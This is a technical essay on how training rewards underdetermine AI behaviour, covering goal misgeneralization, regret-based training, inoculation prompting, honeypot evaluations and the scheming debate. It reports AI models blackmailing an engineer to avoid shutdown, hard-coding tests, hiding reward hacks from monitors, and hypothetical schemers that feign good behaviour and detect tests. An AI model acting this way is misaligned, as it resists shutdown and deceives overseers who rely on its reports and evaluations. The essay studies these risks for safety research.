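The second stage rewarded only the red diamond, yet the model predicts that an agent offered the red diamond and the red cross will choose the cross about 88 percent of the time. When the second stage began, color already supplied half the required value, so the diamond shape gained only 2 instead of 4. Training in the opposite order would reverse the preference.

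The full model also lets agents learn some features faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to account for a small part of the differences between agents. The evidence that first goals persist is stronger, because a version that used only the last stage fitted worse.

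Each agent came from a single random seed, so the study cannot show how much two runs of the same training sequence differ. It also used only one type of network and one kind of task. Even so, a designer who examined only the final reward would often have mispredicted how these agents behaved.

### When a controller handles unseen starting states

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, analyze a problem simple enough for them to prove when training carries over. The state $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers that changes according to

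$$x_h = A x_{h-1} + B u_{h-1}, \qquad u_h = K x_h.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the system, and the controller $K$ sets the control $u$. Training minimizes the sum of the squared lengths of the states over $H$ steps, with no penalty on the control. The best response to a starting state $x_0$ is therefore to send it to zero in one step, which requires $(A + BK)x_0 = 0$. If the starting states used in training cover only some directions, infinitely many controllers are optimal, and they can respond in any way to starting states in the other directions.

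Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient, started from $K = 0$, never learns a response to a direction orthogonal to every state visited in training. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are both the identity and training starts only from states on the first axis, the state stays on that axis. The controller learns to cancel that state but never responds to a start on the second axis.

The result changes if the system itself moves the state. Suppose $A$ swaps two axes and training uses only the start $(1, 0)$, with $H = 2$. Under the untrained controller, the state also visits $(0, 1)$, which is never used as a start in training. With the paper's learning rate, one update makes the controller cancel $(1, 0)$ completely and $(0, 1)$ by half. Training then stops because the cost has reached its minimum. With $H = 18$, one update cancels $(0, 1)$ by 90 percent.

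For $D$ axes visited in turn, the squared error that remains on unseen starts is at most

$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

times the error of an optimal controller that ignores them. The controller improves on unseen starts only because its early, imperfect versions wandered through them. One that began with the right response to $(1, 0)$ and none to $(0, 1)$ would have the lowest possible training cost from the outset and would never learn the missing response.

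This differs from linear regression, where gradient descent from zero picks the best-fitting solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Here the optimal controller with the smallest norm ignores unseen starting states, and policy gradient does not pick it when the system explores, so a designer who applied the regression rule would predict the wrong controller.

For randomly generated systems, the proof by Razin and colleagues covers only the first update. That update helps on average, and also with high probability if the state has enough dimensions. The guaranteed improvement is tiny, only about 1.5 parts in 100 billion for $D = H = 5$ at the largest learning rate the theorem allows for the average result. The improvement was much larger in simulations, with substantial carry-over in the typical run over 20 random seeds, but the proof does not explain why.

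Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to balance a pendulum and to fly a simulated quadcopter. Both fall when nothing controls them, so the networks encountered low positions early in training. The trained networks performed almost perfectly from starting positions lower than those used in training. For comparison, they deliberately trained other networks to do well from the original starting positions and badly from the lower ones. This showed that such networks exist, but ordinary training did not produce them in these tasks.

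### Training on the worst level instead of the average

A designer who doesn't want to rely on exploration can choose training situations in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each situation a level. In a distinguishing level, some policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal loses more than $C$ of the return on the intended goal. In the other levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. Let distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, with all returns between 0 and 1.

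Their first theorem covers ordinary training, which maximizes average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy whose average training return is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ there. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing training level and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy can score within 0.01 of perfect in training and lose more than half the available return in deployment. With $\alpha = 0$, it can score perfectly in training and still lose that much.

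The alternative objective uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the policy's own return:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

The goal of minimax regret training is a policy whose highest regret across all levels is as low as possible. The second theorem states that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of the levels. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is best in every level and has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, so its average regret over any mixture is also at most $\varepsilon$.

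This objective requires a policy to meet $\varepsilon$ in every level, so the policy can't concentrate its whole shortfall in a few rare levels, as it could under an average. This also makes the same $\varepsilon$ much harder to reach.

Regret also works better than worst-case return for choosing training mazes. If some mazes have no solution, every policy earns 0 on them, so a method that trains on the lowest return would keep choosing them. A method that selects for high regret ignores them because their regret is 0.

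### The cheese mazes and where the method fails

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-world tasks. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. Ordinary training, which drew levels at random, needed the following shares to generalize well.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse looks for cheese, usually in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
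| A mouse looks for cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| A mouse collects keys to open chests | Collect more keys than it needs | About 10% |

So a few informative examples may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun training levels prevented the problem, but that share would have failed in two of these tasks.

One regret-based method stores high-regret levels and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalized well when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. When ACCEL could use the exact best return for each level, it succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

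The method can fail if no distinguishing level comes up during training. Replay alone cannot help when $\alpha = 0$, because it only repeats levels that have already come up. ACCEL succeeded even then, but only in a version whose edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner.

Regret is also hard to estimate, because the best possible return is usually unknown. A realistic estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has earned in the level. If the best possible return is 0.8 but the agent has never earned more than 0.2, its estimated regret when it earns 0.2 is 0, while its true regret is 0.6. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

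The theorem also assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. The coding model's general and hard-coded programs both earn 1 on every prompt where the plain tests accept both. Neither has any regret there, so minimax regret training does not favor the general program. It can fix ties that arise because training left out a situation, but not those that arise because the tests miss a difference. The guarantee covers only the levels in the designer's collection.

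### Language models with similar scores and different behavior

For language models, the clearest evidence comes from comparisons in which different training produces nearly the same score on one test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. These tests, called honeypots, give the model an unethical way to achieve its assigned goal. The results below are averages over three honeypot tests for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

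| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models look equivalent on the honeypots alone, but in a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice showed the least misaligned behavior overall. Training on honeypots had improved the honeypot score without reducing misbehavior on the audit's held-out measures. Kutasov and colleagues note that such training is risky because it makes a test less able to detect a problem that is still there.

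Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on honeypots, shows the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they show what a test score leaves open more directly than what a reward leaves open. In another experiment, four versions of a smaller model went through the same reinforcement learning. Three had first been trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Those three had better alignment scores than the fourth, and the advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. As in Brown and Young's mazes, earlier training still affected behavior after later training on the same reward.

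A model penalized for writing about shortcuts can also avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which hacking-related terms fell by 61 percent while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

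### The same reward under a different prompt

The wording of training prompts can change what a model learns from the same feedback. In inoculation prompting, the designer trains the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that this reduced the behavior at test time. Instructions that drew out more of the behavior before training tended to reduce it more when used in training.

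*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a formal explanation. Suppose the feedback pulls the model toward a distribution $q$, and the untrained model has distribution $\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)$ when the prompt contains the instruction $s$. Training still has to raise the log-probability of an output $y$ by

$$\log q(y) - \log \pi_0(y \mid s).$$

In the coding example, suppose 20 percent of the programs in $q$ are hard-coded. Under the ordinary prompt, the model starts at 3 percent, so the required increase in log probability is $\log(0.20/0.03) \approx 1.90$. If an instruction to hard-code the answers raises the starting rate to 15 percent, the required increase is only $\log(0.20/0.15) \approx 0.29$. The prompt already produces most of the hard-coding, so training has less to build into the model's default behavior.

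The same reasoning works in reverse. Kutasov and colleagues trained on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to be ruthless, which reduced misbehavior further. The instruction made good behavior less likely at the start, so training had to increase it more.

Reinforcement learning complicates this explanation because $q$ is not fixed. An instruction to hard-code makes the model write more hard-coded programs during training, and the tests then reward more of them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Wong and colleagues found the technique only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has nonetheless used it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

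The unwanted behavior may also return under certain prompts, which a test that used only default prompts would miss. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts instructed the model to be malicious, this effect almost disappeared under ordinary prompts. But the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" brought it back to some degree. Even a prompt about writing secure code had some effect.

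*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses prompts to label training examples according to how the designer evaluates them. The model is meant to learn how its behavior should differ between weak and strong evaluation, and then to behave well when given a label for stronger evaluation than any it trained on. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

### Building cases where the candidates disagree

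A useful test starts with a list of policies that would all have earned the full training reward. For a coding model, the list might include one that always writes general programs, one that always hard-codes, one that hard-codes unless the prompt mentions a review, and one that hard-codes only on difficult tasks. The designer then looks for cases where these policies behave differently. The table shows the results of running each policy's program on inputs that the visible tests do not contain.

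| Case | Always general | Always hard-codes | Hard-codes unless reviewed | Hard-codes only on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, review mentioned | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Easy task, no review mentioned | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Hard task, review mentioned | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

Three of the four policies would pass the first case, and adding any number of similar cases would not distinguish those three. Across all three cases, each policy has a different pattern of results.

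A wrong answer on a hard task may only mean the model lacks the skill. The designer should therefore also check whether the program reproduces the visible answers, which would point to hard-coding. Similarly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well agents in their mazes achieved both the proxy goal and the intended one.

Several findings above affect which cases to include and when to run them:

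- Run the test after the last stage of training, on the model that users will get, since later stages can strengthen or weaken what earlier ones taught.
- Include prompts that resemble the instructions used in training, even if users are unlikely to write them.
- Keep the cases out of training, and keep a second, quite different set for a separate audit.

Such cases can expose only the policies the designer has listed. Searching for situations with high regret may expose others, if the designer can score the intended behavior in those situations.

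### How many training runs a claim needs

Testing one trained model thoroughly gives little evidence about what the same training would produce next time. Suppose one run in ten produces a model that hard-codes on new prompts. A designer who trains once and tests the resulting model on 10,000 prompts will measure its behavior accurately, but has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. In experiments by Lochab and colleagues, chance alone determined which of three equally likely outputs came to dominate a run.

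The designer should therefore repeat training with different random seeds and decide in advance what counts as a bad run. For the coding model, a bad run could be one where more than 1 percent of the programs in any group of cases are hard-coded. As in an audit of the reference model, if about 300 samples from a group show no hard-coding, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the group's rate is at most 1 percent.

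An average can hide large differences between runs. If 20 runs average 5 percent hard-coding, all of them may be near 5 percent, or one may always hard-code while the other 19 never do. A median hides even more, since it can be zero when nine of the 20 runs always hard-code. It is better to report every run, or at least the spread and the worst run, along with the number of runs. The number matters because the worst of 20 runs has an 88 percent chance of coming from the worst tenth of possible outcomes, compared with 41 percent for the worst of five.

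If all $n$ runs are clean, the designer can calculate an upper bound on the share of bad runs. When a fraction $p$ of runs is bad, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean runs, with no bad ones | Upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
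| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one bad run in 20, the bound rises to about 22 percent. Either bound applies only to the same training procedure and the same test cases. A new dataset, a different starting model or a longer run needs a new test. If the designer tries several procedures and reports only the one with no bad runs, the bound no longer holds.

Few developers can afford to train a large language model 20 times. Repeating only the final stage from one saved model is much cheaper, but the bound then covers only the randomness in that stage. If the saved model already tended to hard-code on new prompts, all 20 final models could have that tendency too. Repeating the whole process with smaller models would also vary the earlier stages, but the designer would need a reason to think the large model behaves like the small ones.

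## Judging a claim that a reward guarantees good behavior

A developer who says that a reward guarantees good behavior could mean any of five things, which require very different evidence. Suppose the coding model behaves acceptably if it hard-codes at most 1 percent of its programs.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

1. Some best policy is acceptable. One example proves this, such as a model that always writes general programs. The developer must also know that no policy earns more, which is obvious for a pass-or-fail reward because the maximum is 1.
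2. The best policy that this training procedure should reach is acceptable. The evidence is a forecast from the starting model, the update rule and any penalty, which the developer then checks on repeated training runs.
3. Every best policy is acceptable. This takes a proof or, in a small environment, an exact calculation of the worst case. A single bad policy with full reward refutes it.
4. Every near-optimal policy is acceptable. The developer also needs the margin and a limit on how far training stops short of the maximum.
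5. Every near-optimal policy is acceptable in deployment too. The developer also needs to know how the situations in deployment differ from those in training.

This order assumes that training reaches the maximum reward. If training stops short of it, the resulting policy can be unacceptable even when every policy that maximizes the reward is acceptable, as in the inspected example.

The reward alone cannot support the claim about deployment if users send kinds of prompts that training left out, because a policy can respond to those prompts in any way without losing training reward. If deployment only changes the mix of prompts, and no kind is more than $k$ times as common as in training, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward in training is within $k\varepsilon$ of the maximum in deployment.

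A model that rarely hard-codes in training can still do so often in deployment. Suppose the reviewer catches half of all hard-coded programs, and one kind of prompt makes up 1 percent of training prompts and 20 percent of deployment prompts. A model that hard-codes on all of those prompts and no others loses only 0.005 in average reward during training and meets the 1 percent standard there. In deployment, it hard-codes 20 percent of its programs.

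### One reward, different verdicts

The table applies the 1 percent standard to the coding model under different tie-breaking rules. "Inspection" means the reviewer who catches hard-coding one time in ten.

| What selects the policy | Hard-coded, tests only | Verdict | Hard-coded, with inspection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case for the designer | 0% | Acceptable | 0% | Acceptable |
| Exact ordinary gradient, long run | Near 0% | Acceptable | Near 0% | Acceptable |
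| Exact natural gradient, long run | 20% | Unacceptable | Near 0% | Acceptable |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.02$ | 20% | Unacceptable | 0.2% | Acceptable |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.2$ | 19% | Unacceptable | 13% | Unacceptable |
| Even split over the best outputs | 50% | Unacceptable | 0% | Acceptable |
| Worst case at the maximum | 100% | Unacceptable | 0% | Acceptable |
| Worst case with a slack of 0.05 | 100% | Unacceptable | 50% | Unacceptable |

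With the plain tests, the ordinary gradient is the only realistic rule that gives an acceptable result, and it does so only because the base model favors the general program.

Inspection changes the verdict in four rows. In the two rows that remain unacceptable, the designed reward is about 0.05 below the maximum, so the small advantage the reviewer gives the general program is not enough to make up the difference.

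### The case for the worst-case standard

If every policy that maximizes the reward is acceptable, it doesn't matter which optimizer, random seed or base model the developer uses, provided that training reaches the maximum. The same guarantee applies if another company trains its own model on the same reward. A forecast of what one training procedure will produce, however, needs new evidence whenever the developer replaces the base model or changes the penalty.

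If a guarantee also covers policies that fall short of the maximum designed reward, the learner matters only through the size of its shortfall. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that passes 98 percent of the time is 0.02 short, whatever algorithm produced it. The developer doesn't need a theory of which policies training tends to produce.

One could object that this standard is unattainable, that it is too strict for a training process that isn't designed to cause harm, and that it describes a maximum that real learners never reach.

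### Some bad policy may always fit the data

The best theoretical support for the first objection concerns rewards that a model learns from data, as in RLHF. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study policies that maximize a learned reward with a small average error on its training data. They measure a policy's regret, its shortfall in intended return on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if regret stays below a limit $L$ for every learned reward with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ and every policy that maximizes that reward. This definition assumes the worst about which sufficiently accurate reward the model learns and, when several policies maximize that reward, which one training delivers.

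A reward model can have a small average error even when a policy that maximizes its reward has the highest possible regret. Suppose a reward model learns from the base coding model's samples, 3 percent of which are the hard-coded program B. If it wrongly gives B a reward of 1 and scores everything else correctly, its average error is 0.03. But a policy that always writes B maximizes the learned reward and has a regret of 1.

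Fluri and colleagues prove that data is unsafe whenever some policy with regret of at least $L$ uses only states and actions whose total probability in the data is below $\varepsilon$. They also prove that no data distribution is safe if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ such high-regret policies and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a hundred separate ways to hard-code would make every data distribution unsafe. Their example is a chatbot that can give a harmful answer in countless styles, such as with an emoji in place of every space. The data will hardly cover some of these styles, so the learned reward can be wrong about them with little increase in its average error on the data.

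The same work shows when this cannot happen. If every state and action has a positive probability in the data $D$, a small enough error guarantees low regret. It is sufficient that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{range} J_{r^*}}{\operatorname{range} r^*} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L,$$

where the range is the highest value minus the lowest. For the three programs and $L = 1$, the right side is $0.03/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.021$. A direct calculation gives a threshold of 0.03, because a false reward for B costs exactly that much error. The formula is therefore reasonable for a small problem. But with about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, the least likely text has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and no real reward model could be accurate enough to meet the condition.

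A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the base model writes some bad output once in a million attempts, and $\beta = 0.2$. If the learned reward for that output were about 4.7, the best penalized policy would write it 99 percent of the time, even if every other output earned 1. The mistake would add only about 0.000005 to the learned reward's average error over the base model's outputs. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF when every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy rarely gives. Their positive result for penalized training is also weaker, since it guarantees only that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy.

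Capping the learned reward at 1 would help in this example. If the passing programs kept their correct scores, the earlier limit of seven in a million would apply to the bad output.

So the objection seems right for broad claims about large models. A developer can still meet the standard for a narrower claim, such as one about a small environment or a fixed list of situations with a reliable check in each. If the standard is out of reach, the developer can argue from the training process but should not say that the reward guarantees good behavior. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case and that their definition ignores how likely a bad reward is. They describe their results as weak evidence that basic alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

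### Training is not an adversary

Gradient training does not search for the most harmful policy that earns full reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related criticism of worst-case values in alignment theory. Such values describe a capable and malicious agent, whereas the usual worry is an agent that does harm as a side effect of pursuing the wrong goal.

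Their criticism applies to the lowest return of any policy. The pessimistic value covers only policies that maximize the designed reward, so it doesn't assume malice. In the coding example with inspection, the lowest return of any policy is 0, but the pessimistic value is 1.

Training can also favor a bad policy without anyone intending it, for example when the base model already tends to hard-code. The fact that training is not adversarial is therefore not evidence of good behavior. A developer who relies on it is making a claim about a particular training procedure, and should support that claim by auditing the starting model and repeating the training runs.

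Marklund and colleagues are more helpful on what should count as unacceptable. They define two reference values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which they make precise by taking the one with the shortest computer program. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic if

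$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

At $\eta = 0$ the threshold is the baseline value, and at $\eta = 1$ it is the orthogonal value. In the example of a 48-by-48 grid, people gradually move the state toward a square they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so the threshold for $\eta = 0.5$ is 3.9. Another example is a player who has spent a long time building a city in the video game Minecraft. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no city, but it would also contain none of the structures the player detests. It would therefore be a catastrophe, though far better than what a malicious agent would build.

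A threshold like this can be used together with a stricter standard. Suppose programmers without the coding model achieve an intended return of 0.7, and unrelated output achieves 0. With $\eta = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.35. The filtered model has an intended return of 0.8, which is well above the threshold but fails the 1 percent standard. A model that always hard-codes is far below the threshold.

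The definition averages over everything that could happen when the designer builds the agent, so a reward can meet it even if some training runs produce bad agents. If 19 of 20 agents in the grid earned 9 and the last earned 0, the average would be 8.55, which is above the baseline. A developer should therefore also apply the threshold to each training run.

### Real learners stop short of the maximum

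If the worst case is taken over all policies whose reward is within some slack of the maximum, it also covers learners that stop short by that much. Adding slack can only lower the worst case. However, a learner that predictably stops well short of the maximum can be safer than a perfect maximizer, and a result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports this.

The paper considers a very capable agent that maximizes a reward for outcomes, and asks how much information about the intended reward the designed reward must contain. If the agent's intended return is to reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the number of bits must be at least

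$$\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The number $v$ is the average intended return from maximizing a reward that contains no information about what people want, plus half a standard deviation. The number $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. We need $p$ because a reward that identifies only one safe outcome is useless if that outcome is impossible, so the reward has to identify a long list of alternatives.

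The result depends on the paper's tie-breaking rule, which uses a numbering of outcome distributions unrelated to the intended reward. The theorem would be false under the optimistic rule. A constant reward contains no information, but it makes every policy optimal, so an optimistic analyst would assume the agent picks the best one.

The paper concludes that a safe reward would need a prohibitive amount of information, but this conclusion depends heavily on the values assumed. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.001$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily achievable. The paper gets much larger figures for a coding agent by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify. But if many outcomes are safe, it can take far fewer bits to identify a safe one than to describe it in full.

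The theorem also assumes that the intended rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer anything about similar outcomes from learning that one is good. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but the agent still can't infer anything about one group from another. Human preferences are surely more regular than this, so the result is more useful for explaining how a catastrophe could happen than for estimating how much information safety requires.

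The paper's last theorem, which bears on the objection, shows that for any positive amount of information, some reward and strength of KL penalty together do better than the best policy chosen without any information (under a mild condition). Limited optimization can therefore make a crude reward useful. But the theorem doesn't specify which strength to use, and a developer who relies on weak optimization loses the protection when a later run optimizes harder. The paper also leaves open when a system is safe if the developer stops training early and then deploys it with fixed parameters, which is how most language models reach users.

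### Which well-rewarded model is typical

A developer who can't guarantee good behavior in the worst case needs some idea of which well-rewarded model training will produce. The best-known dispute about this concerns scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later.

The counting argument for expecting schemers starts from a reward that several kinds of model would maximize. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants coins will do well, as will one that wants reward. But a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run might also collect coins, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can make paperclips later. This model is a schemer, and its goal could just as well be staples or any of countless other long-term goals. If this strategy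 works, far more schemers than other models earn full reward, so on this argument training will probably produce a schemer.

The strict version of this argument assumes that training is equally likely to produce each model. This is the neutral belief again, and it has the same weakness, because the answer depends on what one counts. If there are one general program and 1,000 hard-coded variants, treating every program as equally likely gives a 99.9 percent chance of hard-coding, while treating the two kinds of program as equally likely gives 50 percent.

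Carlsmith has similar doubts about the strict version. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat at a Mexican restaurant even if Chinese restaurants outnumber Mexican ones ten to one. Carlsmith also notes that training is a powerful form of selection. If schemers outnumbered other models by $2^{100}$ to 1, but each training step could halve the number of candidates, 100 steps would be enough to overcome the difference, provided the steps favored non-schemers. When both kinds of model earn the same reward, the reward cannot favor non-schemers. The preference would have to come from implicit regularization, or scheming would have to lower reward, for example through the extra reasoning it takes.

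Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless we have good reason to rule it out. This seems fair, but it does not imply any particular probability. Carlsmith's estimate of about 25 percent is a judgment, and it applies to a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

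Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all functions that fit those examples get most other problems wrong, yet the trained network generalized. They also describe an experiment showing that networks that generalize badly do exist. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that fit the training data almost perfectly but were less than 53 percent accurate on new data, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent.

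This is strong evidence against an even split over functions. It is much weaker evidence against scheming, because a schemer would also do well on new problems of the same kind. The CoinRun agent similarly stayed competent in new levels while it pursued the wrong goal.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. This does not follow from their criticism of counting, because refuting one argument for scheming does not make scheming unlikely. They give other reasons, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behavior abruptly when it sees an opportunity. They also doubt that a model has a separate slot for its goal that training could fill with anything. These points deserve weight, but they only sketch the first, and neither supports a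 figure as low as 0.1 percent.

Some replies to Belrose and Pope count settings of the network's weights instead of functions. This count correctly predicts that networks generalize, because a simple function leaves most of the weights free, so many settings produce it. But the count could favor either side on scheming. If specifying the intended goal takes 20 more bits than letting the goal be anything, schemers would be about a million times as common as models with the intended goal. If the machinery for scheming also takes 30 bits, those models would instead be about a thousand times as common as schemers. The count doesn't settle the question without measurements of these quantities.

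*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one chooses the chord's endpoints, its position along a radius or its midpoint at random. The paper still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works. That seems the most reasonable position.

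### Reward combined with a prior

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine two factors: how strongly training reinforces the behavior that a motivation produces, and a prior that covers everything else. In their basic model, several kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

- The model wants reward, or something closely tied to it.
- The model is a schemer.
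- The model has a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the best-rewarded behavior.

Different considerations about the prior favor different motivations. Counting the possible motivations of each kind favors schemers over models that want reward. A preference for fast computation favors the patchwork, which needs less reasoning. Pretraining on human text may favor the motivation that the developer intended.

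Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian updating. The formula for the KL penalty has the same form, but the factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ now multiplies the prior odds of two motivations. Motivations that earn the same reward keep their prior odds. The model therefore clarifies what the disagreement is about, but resolving it requires evidence about the prior.

A smaller $\beta$ magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reward. If following the developer's intentions lowers the reward by 0.05 because some tests are wrong, the odds of the intended motivation fall by a factor of 1.3 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 12 at $\beta = 0.02$. Mallen and Shlegeris note that current models often finish training without learning certain rewarded shortcuts because they never tried them, so a good motivation can survive even if another would earn more reward.

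They also acknowledge that the order of events may matter more than their model allows. An AI penalized for a shortcut early in training may never try a subtler version that would earn reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations may change through reflection or exchanges between AIs. Anthropic's *persona selection model* puts more weight on pretraining, where an AI learns to write realistic human characters. On this view, the prior would favor human-like characters over arbitrary goals, though not all human characters are good.

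Testing helps less against schemers than against other bad models. A developer can offer a model a real reward for harmful behavior and see whether it accepts. A reward-seeking model should accept, but a schemer trying to get deployed has a reason to refuse. So good test results are weaker evidence if the model can recognize the test.

None of these accounts supports a claim that every best policy is acceptable. At most, they support a forecast about a particular training procedure.

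### Questions for anyone who claims a guarantee

- Does the claim cover some best policy, the one this training should reach, every best policy, or every near-optimal policy?
- How did you measure the intended behavior, and what kinds of bad behavior could that measure miss?
- What is the highest possible designed reward, and how far short of it did the trained model stop?
- What is the best-rewarded bad policy you know of, and would your search have found a flaw that you had planted?
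- If the claim depends on the training procedure, how many runs did you do, and how did the worst one behave?
- Which kinds of prompts will be new or more common in deployment?
- If you expect good behavior because it is typical of well-rewarded models, what are you counting, and why would training favor each of those things equally?
- Which changes to the base model, the reward or the length of training would require new evidence?
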